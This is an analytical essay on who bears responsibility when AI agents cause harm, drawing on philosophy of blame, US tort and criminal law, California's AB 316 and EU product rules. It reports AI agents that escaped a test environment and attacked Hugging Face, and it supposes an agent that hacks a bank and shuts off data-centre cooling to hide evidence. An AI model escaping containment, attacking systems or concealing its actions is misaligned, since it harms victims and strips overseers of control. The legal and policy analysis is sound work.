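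Other commenters on Krueger's post showed that usage depends on the field. Erich Grunewald pointed out that in aviation an "accident" is an unplanned and undesired loss. Olivier Coutu wrote that road safety specialists are giving up the word because it suggests that nobody is at fault. Steven Byrnes disagreed, citing President Carter's commission on the "accident" at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, whose report assigned plenty of blame. These anecdotes do not settle how most people would understand the word when an AI company uses it.

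Replacing the word is also difficult. When one commenter suggested "recklessness", Rob Bensinger objected that researchers who don't feel reckless at work would decide the warning was not about them. That term would also shift the argument from the machine's danger to the developer's state of mind.

Byrnes had a more basic worry about dropping the distinction. He wanted a way to distinguish a catastrophe in which an AI kills everyone against the wishes of the people who turned it on from one in which those people wanted that outcome. In his experience, newcomers assume that any warning about extinction is about villains, however often he tells them otherwise. Krueger thought that "unintentional" would usually be a better word than "accident", and that a known side effect is not an accident.

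The disagreement narrowed when Byrnes agreed that accident and misuse are a poor pair of alternatives. Byrnes offered a case that fits neither, in which two countries fight a war with advanced AI on both sides and the crossfire kills everyone. A case can also fit both. In an example from the research group AI Impacts, a man called Bob gets a great business and an AI gains control of the future, at everyone else's expense. This requires both misuse by Bob and a misaligned AI.

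A commenter on *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* suggested borrowing a finer scale from law. The examples in the last column apply that scale to the bank case.

| Term | State of mind | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The person wants the harm | Brown orders the break-in |
| Oblique intent | The person knows that the harm will follow as a side effect | A developer sells the agent although it is sure that customers will rob banks with it |
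| Recklessness | The person knows that the harm might follow | A developer releases the agent after its own tests show that it can attack banks |
| Negligence | The person should have known | A developer skips those tests |
| Accident | Nobody could have expected the person to know | A developer tests the agent thoroughly and finds nothing |

These terms describe people rather than events, so when Brown makes his vague request, the theft may be an accident on his part and reckless on the developer's. A single label for the whole event can't cover both. The scale seems to meet Krueger's complaint because it has names for accepting a known danger. It also keeps the distinction Byrnes wanted between harm that somebody intended and harm that nobody intended.

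### When nobody had control

Krueger thinks culpable people are easy to find, but the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that sometimes no one is culpable. His premise is that we can fairly hold people responsible only for what they control, and that control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose among alternatives.

This premise gives clear answers for ordinary machines. The manufacturer specifies how the machine will behave, and an operator who follows the manual takes over control and therefore responsibility. Someone who burns down his house with an ordinary candle is at fault, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because no one who lights a candle expects that. This resembles the distinction between misuse and malfunction, except that the operator need not have meant any harm.

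Matthias's other premise is that a machine that keeps learning breaks this arrangement. He imagines an elevator that adapts to traffic in an office building and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, at great cost to the business. The operator gave no such command, and the manufacturer could not have predicted it because the elevator had changed its own settings after leaving the factory. Such errors are not defects in the usual sense either, since a system that learns by trial and error has to make some. Matthias concludes that nobody had enough control to be responsible, and that society must either give up these machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap.

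The agency framing fits this argument well. If the agent really chose the robbery in a way that neither Brown nor the developer could have foreseen, Matthias would say that neither can justly be blamed for it. An agent like Brown's may have stopped learning before its release, which gives the developer a better chance to test it than the elevator company had. But the developer still cannot list in advance everything the agent might do.

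Matthias gives the best reply to his own argument in a footnote, where he says the manufacturer might still be responsible for *selling* such elevators if it did not warn buyers properly. He calls this "a different point", but it removes much of the responsibility gap. People may be unable to foresee or control a particular theft, but they can foresee that an unsupervised agent with access to hacking tools may do something terrible, and they control the decision to release it.

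Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) develop this reply in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*. They argue that a car company's manager can be culpable for putting a vehicle on public roads while knowing that nobody can predict its behavior well enough. They are less sure about engineers, who have less power over such decisions. If they are right, a gap in blame exists only when harm occurs despite proper care in design and release.

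Some philosophers accept that nobody may be culpable for some of the harm AI causes. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss a paper by Simpson and Müller, who point out that bridges sometimes collapse without anyone being culpable. Society accepts this as long as the builders took all reasonable precautions, and Simpson and Müller would treat AI the same way, provided that its failure rate is as low as technology allows. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that engineers know what reasonable care means for a bridge, but people still disagree about what it means for AI. They also don't want engineers to decide this alone. Courts in English-speaking countries once relied heavily on doctors' opinions of what counted as good practice, but have moved away from this because those opinions were sometimes unreasonable or self-interested.

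They argue more broadly that there are four gaps, and that Matthias described only the one in culpability. A gap in *moral accountability* occurs when people cannot explain their actions to one another, as when a doctor cannot give a patient the reasons for an AI-assisted diagnosis. A gap in *public accountability* occurs when citizens cannot get an explanation for a government decision. A gap in *active responsibility* occurs when people who design or use AI don't recognize their duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to carry it out. These gaps can arise without a machine that learns. Large bureaucracies, for example, have long caused harm for which no individual seems culpable, which philosophers call "the problem of many hands".

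Separating the gaps matters because closing one may leave the others open. A compensation fund could repay Zonda's clients without anyone explaining the robbery or becoming more careful. Separating the gaps also limits what Matthias's argument can prove, because the developer would still have a duty to retrain the model even if there were a gap in culpability.

### When the nearest person takes the blame

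The public rarely accepts that no one is to blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how a human operator with limited control may instead take the blame for a system's failure, which protects the reputation of the technology. The term refers to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

She argues that automation moves control away from operators while rules and customs leave responsibility with them. When something goes wrong, people look at whoever was at the controls. This happened at Three Mile Island in 1979, where operators made a partial meltdown worse by shutting off emergency pumps because they thought the reactor had too much water. No instrument in the control room directly showed the level of cooling water in the steam generator. A clogged pipe had been causing trouble for weeks, but managers chose not to shut down the reactor.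 Newspapers blamed "human error", meaning the operators' errors and not those of the designers or managers.

Under the US certification standards that Elish describes, an autopilot is functioning correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. Research has shown that people are bad at taking over suddenly in an emergency. But if the autopilot hands over on time and the plane crashes, the pilot is by definition the only part of the system that can have failed. Elish sees this pattern in the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed 228 people. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew responded wrongly. American headlines focused on the pilots, although Airbus already knew about the problem and had begun replacing the sensors.

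When Uber's car crashed, a safety driver was behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The local police chief soon suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges. People have therefore blamed the same crash on a faulty vision system, on commercial pressure and on an inattentive employee, and each explanation suggests that somebody different should change.

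Elish does not claim that operators are innocent, and she accepts that the actions of plant workers helped cause the accident at Three Mile Island. She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. The blame fell on the manufacturer and its software. The technicians had no way of seeing the error, and the machine plainly failed to do what its designers intended. Her other cases are famous accidents chosen to illustrate her idea, so they cannot show how often operators take the blame unfairly.

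AI agents could easily create crumple zones. Suppose Brown's agent had asked him to approve each step, and he had clicked "yes" forty times without reading closely, including once for the transfer from Zonda. That approval would make Brown look in charge, though he understood very little of what he approved. Matthias and Elish would probably both think he lacked real control. Matthias would conclude that Brown is not responsible, while Elish would expect people to blame him anyway.

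### Why people compete over the description

If a description can move blame, people will try to influence it. The political scientist Deborah Stone gave the standard account of this in "Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas" (*Political Science Quarterly*, 1989). She argued that people turn a bad situation into a political problem by telling a story about what caused it. A successful story establishes who must stop what they are doing, pay or face punishment, and gives authority to whoever claims they can fix the problem.

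*Developing Causal Stories*, a textbook chapter from Maricopa Community Colleges, lists Stone's four types of causal story. In an accidental story, the harm comes from fate or luck, as with a hurricane. In an intentional story, people such as cigarette manufacturers knowingly caused the harm. In an inadvertent story, deliberate actions had unforeseen or careless side effects. In a mechanical story, the harm comes through something that has no will of its own but that people designed to work in a certain way. Brown's explicit order makes the robbery an intentional story, while his vague request could support any of the other three.

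Applied to AI, this account predicts that a developer would prefer either an accidental story or an intentional one about somebody else. The developer would emphasize Brown's criminal order if he gave one, and the unpredictability of the technology if he did not. The victims would favor a story in which the responsible party can afford to pay. Brown probably can't repay millions of dollars, so Zonda has reason to describe even his explicit crime as a failure of the developer's safeguards. Regulators would favor stories in which better oversight would have prevented the harm, because these justify their powers. But a regulator that had approved the agent would have the opposite motive, and might prefer to blame a criminal whom no inspection could have stopped.

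Dagon, a commenter on Krueger's post, made a similar prediction about Krueger, that people would correctly see a new word for "accident" as an attempt to turn "a risk that might happen" into a risk that particular companies are imposing on everyone. Krueger's motive does not make him wrong, just as a developer can have an interest in calling something misuse and still be right.

It would count against these predictions if a company announced that its own model was misaligned when it could plausibly have blamed a customer or contractor, although a company might do this to protect its reputation for honesty. Company statements about the incidents of 2026 provide some real cases.

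### Which comes first, the category or the judgement?

Stone's account suggests that people often decide whom they want to hold responsible and then choose a description to match. García-Corral's *Framing attributions* gives the political example of people crediting their own party with good outcomes and blaming its opponents for bad ones. People can also choose different causes without being biased. Hanley's *What Caused the Bhopal Gas Tragedy?* cites John Stuart Mill's observation that the choice of cause depends on "the purpose we have in view". A lawyer looking for someone to sue and an engineer looking for something to repair could truthfully name different causes of the same robbery.

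The description can also influence the judgement. Weiss (1989) argued in *The powers of problem definition* that a problem's definition can precede policymaking, form part of it, or result from it, and that it seems to affect what governments do in each case. The direction of influence therefore has to be determined case by case.

The cleanest test would be an experiment that gives everyone the same facts, changes only the label at random, and asks who should pay for the damage or repair the system. FrameWorks Institute's *The Case for Explanatory Stories* (2020) reports something close to this. A story that explained the wider causes of a problem made people more likely to see a role for public systems in solving it, while a story about an individual had no detectable effect on their sense of collective responsibility. But the explanatory story presumably gave people information that the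 other lacked, so the result does not show what a label does alone.

For real events, the order in which things happened can help show whether a label influenced blame. Newspapers reported a "computer malfunction" in the Therac-25 after months of inquiry had already assigned fault to its manufacturer, so the headline cannot explain the finding. In the Uber case, the description changed because investigators learned that engineers had turned off the brake. That fact would have changed many people's view of the company whether or not they called the crash an accident.

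The autopilot standard is better evidence that a category can shift responsibility. Regulators defined a working autopilot before any particular crash, so nobody could have chosen the definition to fit that crash. An investigator who wants to blame the autopilot's designers now has to argue against the definition as well as the evidence. This is true even though the definition may only record an older judgement, since US rules have long made the pilot directly responsible for the aircraft.

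## Who pays for the harm under each description in civil law

Civil law, under which an injured party sues for compensation, has rough equivalents of all three descriptions. A malfunction resembles a product defect, misuse can give the manufacturer a defense, and independent action can be compared to the actions of an employee, for which the employer is liable. Each legal category has conditions that one of the parties must prove, and these do not always match the ordinary meaning of the term.

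In *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?*, Stan (August 2026) wrote that "nobody is quite sure" who is liable if an agent hacks a company when no human told it to. But courts have long dealt with dangerous products, criminals who exploit other people's carelessness, and disobedient employees. If Zonda sued the developer because Brown could not repay millions of dollars, the bank's lawyers would have to decide which of these the agent most resembles.

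### Malfunction and product defect

Product liability is attractive to a claimant because, at least in principle, a manufacturer can owe compensation for a defect even if it was careful. In most US states, Zonda would have to prove that:

1. the agent is a product that the defendant supplied commercially;
2. it was defective when the defendant supplied it;
3. the defect caused the harm; and
4. product law covers that kind of harm.

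The first step is uncertain because judges have often treated software as a service, or its output as speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a case about a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida allowed product claims against a chatbot app to proceed insofar as they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. That was an early ruling, and it doesn't bind California's courts. Other claimants have also made product claims. In Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, a plaintiff from Hawaii calls OpenAI's systems "defectively designed products".

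At the second step, the law departs from the everyday idea of a malfunction. A *manufacturing* defect is a deviation from the maker's own design, such as a crack in one bottle out of thousands. But every customer receives essentially the same model, so Zonda would more likely claim a *design* defect, meaning the whole line is unsafe, or a failure to warn.

California's supreme court set out two tests for defective design in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978). Under the first, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the second, the claimant shows that the design caused the injury, and the manufacturer must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Zonda could point to safeguards the developer left out, such as a filter for hacking plans or a rule that a person must approve large transfers. The agent's competence would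 not defeat this claim, because a product can perform a task efficiently and still have a defective design.

The word "malfunction" matters more when the claimant cannot identify the flaw. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), an influential summary of US law by the American Law Institute, lets a jury infer a defect if the accident is of a kind that ordinarily results from one and nothing else fully explains it. This rule, called the malfunction doctrine, suits new brakes that fail on their first trip. The developer would argue that it doesn't suit an agent that compared several plans and carried out the most profitable one. If a judge agreed, Zonda would need experts and training records to prove a specific flaw. The facts and the defendant are the same whether the event is called malfunction or agency, but calling it a malfunction could make the claim much cheaper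 to prove.

Zonda may still lose, because US product law mainly covers injuries and property damage, and courts are reluctant to compensate purely financial losses, even in negligence claims. After a huge gas leak near Los Angeles, California's supreme court ruled in 2019 that local businesses could not recover such losses from the gas company. A developer would probably argue that the same rule covers money missing from bank accounts. The bank could reply that theft is different from lost trade, and it would have a much easier case against Brown. Even so, a developer could release a plainly defective agent and owe the bank nothing, however the event is classified.

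### Misuse and the criminal in between

If Brown orders the break-in, the developer can raise two related defenses. It can argue that Brown misused the product, and that his crime was an intervening act that broke the chain of causation between the developer's carelessness and the bank's loss. The fact that Brown committed a crime is not enough to establish either defense.

California's standard jury instructions require a defendant who pleads product misuse to prove that the misuse was "so highly extraordinary that it was not reasonably foreseeable". Similarly, under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965), a third person's crime does not protect a careless defendant if the likelihood of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. A landlord who ignores a broken lock in a building with frequent burglaries can't avoid liability by blaming the burglar.

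Hacking is a very foreseeable use of an AI agent. Developers test for it and train models to refuse it. In its user terms, Anthropic forbids customers to use its services "to obtain unauthorized access to any system or information". That clause would help the company show that Brown broke the rules, but it would also help Zonda show that the company had foreseen this kind of misuse. The defense would be even weaker in Carro and Lagnado's variant, where the developer's own tests had shown that the system could attack banks.

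The developer's best reply would be that it took reasonable precautions and Brown got around them. Foreseeing a crime does not make a company liable for every instance of it, and a claimant still has to prove a defect or a lack of care. If Brown spent weeks disguising his purpose and defeated several good safeguards, a court might well decide that he alone should pay. The harm would be described as misuse whether the safeguards were good or weak, so who pays would depend on their quality.

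Legislators can make the label decisive. The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act (2005) shields US gun makers from most lawsuits over criminal misuse of their guns. It allows some claims for design defects, but if somebody fired the gun in a deliberate criminal act, courts must treat that act as "the sole proximate cause" of the harm. In 2025, the US Supreme Court applied the law to throw out Mexico's lawsuit against Smith & Wesson and another gun company. Under a similar law for AI, Brown's wording would save the developer millions of dollars, because it would no longer matter how foreseeable his crime was.

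### Independent agency and the party behind the agent

With the vague instruction, Zonda could compare the agent to an employee and rely on vicarious liability. The bank would then not need to find a flaw in the model or a mistake by Brown.

One problem with the comparison is that vicarious liability normally passes on to the employer a liability that the employee already has, and an AI system has none because it is not a legal person. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) calls computer programs "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", which makes Brown's agent legally more like a van than a driver. A van doesn't commit wrongs itself, but its owner is liable for using or maintaining it carelessly.

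Even if courts extended the doctrine, they would have to decide who the employer was. Brown gave the instruction and expected to receive the money, while the developer trained the agent and may be able to shut it down. Courts would also have to decide what counts as part of the job. Stealing for Brown might count as doing his work in a forbidden way. If the agent sent the proceeds to its own accounts, Brown could argue that it was no longer working for him, as an employer might if a delivery driver used the van for a private robbery. If a court accepted this, Zonda would be left with a claim against an agent that cannot legally own anything.

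Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin avoid some of these problems in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024). They argue that the law should judge AI programs by objective standards of behavior, because it makes no sense to ask what a program intended, and should hold the people and companies behind the programs responsible. In their view, nobody should be able to lower their duty of care by using a machine instead of a person. For Brown's agent, a court could ask whether a reasonable human assistant, told to make money quickly, would have broken into a bank. A reasonable assistant obviously would not have, and the court could decide this without examining the model's reasoning.

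That would spare Zonda the problem in Shah and colleagues' distinction between mistakes and misalignment, which depends on what the system "knew". It would not settle how to divide the cost between Brown and the developer. A human standard may also fit badly where an agent works much faster than people or makes mistakes that no person would. A judge could adopt parts of Ayres and Balkin's proposal without treating the agent as an employee.

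Gabriel Weil proposes a stricter rule in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Courts would treat training and deploying advanced AI as abnormally dangerous, like blasting with explosives, so developers would pay for harm from that danger even if they had been careful. He also wants punitive damages in smaller cases that could easily have been disasters, because no company could pay for a large enough disaster. Under this rule, a developer would gain little from calling the event a freak malfunction or the AI's independent decision.

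### California's rule against blaming the AI

Defendants have occasionally argued that the AI itself was responsible. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02. *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) describes the case in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of a bill to rule out this argument in California. The committee found no example of a defendant who had used the argument successfully.

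The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), in force since January 1, 2026, applies when a claimant sues a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused the harm. It bars the defense that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The bar applies to the developer, the deployer and Brown, who could not avoid liability by saying that the agent began hacking without being told to.

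The law expressly leaves defendants free to use any other affirmative defense, meaning a reason for escaping liability that the defendant has to prove. It also names three kinds of evidence that they may still present:

- **Causation:** the developer might show that a thief with a stolen password took the money before the agent arrived.
- **Foreseeability:** Brown might show that an ordinary user had no reason to expect a robbery.
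- **Comparative fault:** either of them might show that another person or organization was partly to blame, such as a deployer that gave the agent unnecessary tools, or Zonda for leaving a known hole in its defenses.

Business groups had worried that an earlier version of the bill would keep out these kinds of evidence. The Senate Judiciary Committee replied that claimants would still have to prove every element of their case and defendants could still present evidence against it. CITED, a technology policy group that supported the bill, agreed that the bill would not make a claimant's case easier to prove.

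AB 316 therefore blocks one use of the agency framing but doesn't determine who pays. Courts still have to decide whether an AI agent is a product, what precautions its developer owes to strangers, and whether those strangers can recover lost money. A defendant can try to assign 70% of the fault to Brown, but presumably not to the AI, because that would revive the barred defense for most of the damages.

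The hardest cases under AB 316 will be those in which the developer's defense relies on the agent's independence. The law clearly bars the developer from arguing, "The AI did it, so we are not liable." The developer could also argue, "Nobody could have foreseen that the AI would do it," which seems to be evidence about foreseeability, and the law still allows such evidence. Matthias's responsibility gap depends on this second argument, so AB 316 doesn't close it. In a negligence case, the judge may have to distinguish the two arguments even when they are worded almost identically. The distinction would matter less under product liability, where a claimant can sometimes prove that a design was dangerous without showing that anyone could have predicted the particular accident.

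### The lawsuits over OpenAI's agents

California courts may soon have to apply the new rule. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. OpenAI was both the developer and the user, so it can't blame a customer like Brown. Three lawsuits in San Francisco Superior Court now rely on the attack.

| Claimant and filing date | Defendants | Legal theory | What the claimant wants |
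|---|---|---|---|
| Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), September 29 | OpenAI's company and foundation | Unfair competition, through a breach of California's computer crime law | Injunctions and lawyers' fees |
| Four nonprofits, November 12 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX | Unfair competition | An injunction freezing the most advanced development |
| California's attorney general, November 16 | OpenAI's company and foundation | Public nuisance and unfair competition | Abatement, an injunction and civil penalties |

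According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST expects OpenAI to argue that its agents did the hacking, and cites AB 316 to block that defense. But AB 316 only removes the defense. LASST still has to prove that OpenAI acted knowingly, because the computer crime law covers anyone who "knowingly and without permission" enters a computer system or causes somebody else to. LASST alleges that the company knew its agents were "running amok" without proper safeguards, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*.

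LASST also has to show that it suffered an injury of its own, because the agents didn't attack it. It points to the dozens of hours its staff spent briefing regulators and others about the incident. A 2023 case between the California Medical Association and the insurer Aetna gives this argument some support. The California Supreme Court held that an organization can sue under the unfair competition law if it diverted resources to respond to the practice, as long as it didn't spend them on the lawsuit. Whether AB 316 applies is less clear, because the law refers to AI that allegedly caused harm "to the plaintiff". OpenAI could argue that LASST chose to spend its staff's time and that the agents didn't harm the organization. An OpenAI spokesperson called the incident serious but the lawsuit "completely without merit".

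In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Rob Bonta rejects the agency framing. He refers to "OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face" and dismisses talk of rogue AI as "science fiction fantasies". He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. He also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. This allegation is compatible with his claim that the attack was foreseeable, because a company that has lost control dozens of times has reason to expect it to happen again. The claim would be stronger if many of those occasions came before July.

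In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), the four nonprofits write that the agents "escaped" and that AI agents carried out other attacks "without human control". LASST's founder and its outside lawyer also represent these nonprofits. The agents have a much more active role here than in Bonta's account, but the nonprofits still blame the companies. This suggests that a claimant can use either description against the same defendant. It is weak evidence of how judges would respond, because both complaints come from people who had already decided to sue OpenAI.

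Part of Bonta's case does not depend on how the agents' behavior is described. He alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising strict control and constant oversight of its tests. If those promises were false and likely to deceive people, it makes no difference to this claim whether the agents malfunctioned or pursued a plan of their own.

None of the three claimants is asking for damages for Hugging Face. Civil penalties go to the government, and an injunction only orders the defendant to do something or to stop. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, called Hugging Face "the obvious potential plaintiff" and thought it had "structural reasons" for not suing. A victim may not want to fight a company whose business or goodwill it needs. So Hugging Face, which bore most of the direct cost, may recover nothing from these cases even if OpenAI loses all three.

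The public nuisance claim is closer to what Miller calls remedial responsibility. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with something the public has a right to, and abatement means removing that interference. This can be expensive in California, where an appeals court in *People v. ConAgra* (2017) largely upheld an order for three companies to pay into a fund for removing lead paint from old homes. Bonta argues that the public should not have to "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from unsafe experiments. It is unclear whether a judge would call a software company's testing practices a nuisance, especially if OpenAI has already changed them.

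All three cases are at an early stage. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reported on November 13 that no court had ruled on the nonprofits' claims and no defendant had filed a response. The attorney general sued three days later, and Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Agent Cybersecurity Incidents* (2026) stressed that no court had tested the state's allegations.

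### Anthropic's warning to investors

Anthropic has told potential shareholders that it does not know how courts would treat its agents. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents* reports that the company's prospectus warns that the limits on liability in its contracts may not be "enforceable or adequate". People outside those contracts are a further problem, because a bank like Zonda never agreed to any limit.

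The prospectus also says it is unsettled whether the law would treat AI systems like online platforms, and whether an agent's actions count as a product, a service or something else. These categories could matter more to who pays than malfunction, misuse and agency do. If the agent is a product, Zonda can try to prove a defect. If it is a service, the bank will probably have to prove carelessness. If it is a platform, the developer might claim the protection that US law gives websites for what their users post, although that argument seems weak when the developer's own model planned the robbery.

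Reuters' *Anthropic Says Rogue AI Agents Pose Uncertain Legal Risk For Company* (2026) quotes a passage in which Anthropic lists errors, misalignment and security problems together as ways its agents could cause harm. The company evidently expects that any of them could lead to a claim. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, also gave little weight to an agent's independence when he spoke in Austin in September. He rejected the idea that agents "break loose" by themselves and suggested that liability would fall on developers or on users who instruct the agents. But he asked whether an innocent user, like Brown after the vague request, should be held responsible for a result nobody expected.

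Companies that sell shares have good reason to list every risk, since investors can sue over one that a company hid, so the warning is not an admission of fault. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risk factors in a 335-page filing. In its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated November 2, Anthropic still described the prospectus as incomplete and subject to change.

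A company's candid warnings to investors may nevertheless be used against it in court. Ortutay quotes Anthropic's statement that AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". A company that has published this sentence will find it difficult to argue that nobody could have foreseen such an action. The four nonprofits already use the executives' warnings against the companies.

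### Europe's new product rules and the American bills

The European Union has answered some of the questions on Anthropic's list. Its new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. The 1985 rules still cover older products. The new directive counts software as a product, including AI systems and software used over the internet, and treats the developer as a manufacturer. Free and open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it as part of a business.

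A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how people could reasonably be expected to use the product and whether it can keep learning after release. Under the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behavior "should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm", which covers Matthias's elevator almost exactly. The manufacturer is exempt if the state of scientific knowledge made the defect impossible to discover, though member states may restrict this exemption.

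The directive also makes defects easier to prove. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. The court must also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if the claimant shows that an "obvious malfunction" caused the damage in reasonably foreseeable use. The preamble's example is an exploding glass bottle. If a case is so technical that proof would be excessively difficult, the claimant may only have to show that the product was likely defective, or that the defect likely caused the harm. The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

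Disclosure could matter a great deal in AI cases. Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public material and a few dozen redacted messages. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that he accused the company of stonewalling the investigation. If an attorney general has trouble getting the evidence, an ordinary claimant will probably have more trouble.

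"Obvious malfunction" is the clearest example so far of a label with legal force. An agent that deletes a customer's family photos while tidying a folder would probably qualify, but one that skillfully breaks into a stranger's computer might not, because it hasn't obviously stopped working. The claimant could still rely on disclosure or the rule for complex cases, so the label affects how hard the case is to prove but doesn't change who the defendant is.

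Classifying the harm as misuse matters less in the EU than it might elsewhere. If a defect and a third party's act both caused the damage, the third party's act does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the victim. A developer whose agent lacked proper safeguards would owe full compensation even if a criminal gave the order, and could then try to recover money from the criminal.

Zonda could not claim under the directive, because only individuals can. The directive covers death, injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property, and loss of data. It does not cover property used only for professional purposes, data used for any professional purpose, or purely financial losses. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for claims that depend on fault. It would have given claimants access to evidence about high-risk systems and, under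 certain conditions, a presumption that the defendant's fault caused what the AI did. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. A European bank with Zonda's problem would have to rely on each country's ordinary law of fault.

The AI LEAD Act, a bill that US senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and let people sue developers in federal court for defective designs and missing warnings. A deployer could also be liable if it substantially modified a system or deliberately misused it. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would instead protect developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors use their models, provided the developers publish certain information about those models. Either bill will have to be reintroduced if Congress does not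 pass it before its term ends in January 2027.

### Dividing a $10 million loss

An example with invented figures shows how much the legal finding can matter. Suppose that Brown's agent shuts off the cooling in Zonda's data center to hide evidence of its actions, and ruins servers worth $10 million. The agent steals nothing and the damage is physical, which avoids the problem of purely economic loss. Brown has no money and no insurance, but the developer can afford to pay.

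| Finding | Developer pays | Brown pays | Zonda is left with |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model had a defective design, and the developer is fully liable | $10 million | $0 | $0 |
| Brown's crime was unforeseeable, so only Brown is liable | $0 | $0 of the $10 million he owes | $10 million |
| Developer 60% at fault and Brown 40%, each liable for the whole loss | $10 million | $0 of the $4 million he owes the developer | $0 |
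| Developer 60% at fault and Brown 40%, each liable only for their own share | $6 million | $0 of the $4 million he owes Zonda | $4 million |
| Developer 60% at fault and Zonda 40% | $6 million | $0 | $4 million |

The two rows that split fault between the developer and Brown use the same percentages, but Zonda's losses are very different because states have different rules about who bears the loss when a wrongdoer can't pay. California generally makes each defendant liable for all of a victim's financial losses, while some other states limit each defendant's liability to its own share of the fault. If Brown could pay, Zonda would get the full $10 million under either rule.

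The table also shows why a developer might spend heavily to argue that Brown's crime was unforeseeable. Suppose both sides believe there is a 70% chance that a court will find it foreseeable, and that the developer would then owe the full $10 million. Ignoring legal costs, Zonda's claim is worth 0.7 × $10 million, or $7 million. An internal test showing that the model could attack banks might easily raise their estimate to 80%, which would add $1 million to a reasonable settlement.

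## What criminal law and reporting rules cover

A civil court can make a company pay for harm that nobody there wanted. To convict someone of a crime, a prosecutor usually has to prove what the defendant knew or intended, so whether a person or the AI agent chose to break into a computer matters much more in a criminal case. State laws on reporting AI incidents depend mostly on how many people were hurt and how much property was lost. In 2026, AI models that were being tested by their developers broke into other organizations' computers. Those break-ins probably fall outside both the main federal hacking law and the state reporting rules.

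### What a prosecutor would have to prove

The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, contains several offenses with different mental elements, the legal term for the state of mind an offense requires.

| Offense | State of mind about the act | State of mind about the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking in and obtaining information | Intentional | None required |
| Breaking in to commit fraud | Knowing | Intent to defraud |
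| Sending code or commands that damage a computer | Knowing | Intentional |
| Breaking in and recklessly causing damage | Intentional | Reckless |
| Breaking in and causing damage and loss | Intentional | None required |

These offenses require an intentional break-in, so none of them covers someone who carelessly let one happen. Recklessness is enough only for the damage that follows.

The act fits a human attacker well. If Brown orders the agent to infiltrate accounts at Zonda, his message is strong evidence of his intent. Using an agent doesn't protect him, because another federal statute punishes anyone who "willfully causes" a criminal act as if they had committed it themselves. If he asks only for quick money, a prosecutor would struggle to show that he intended anyone to enter the bank's computers, so there may be no obvious criminal defendant even though Zonda loses the same amount.

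A company is harder to prosecute because it has no mind of its own. American courts attribute an employee's intent to the company if the employee was doing their job and meant at least partly to benefit the company. eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* (2026) quotes law professor Gabriel Weil as saying that OpenAI would be liable if a human employee had broken into Hugging Face. The law treats an AI agent "very differently, at least for now," he wrote. Another law professor, Matthew Tokson, doubted that courts were ready to find a guilty state of mind in anything that isn't human.

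Testing complicates the question of intent, because the developers wanted their models to hack something. KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, reported that OpenAI's models "were told to hack" but not to break into another company's servers. Staff who direct a model at a practice target have permission to attack that target, and intending to do so doesn't mean they intend to enter a third party's computer.

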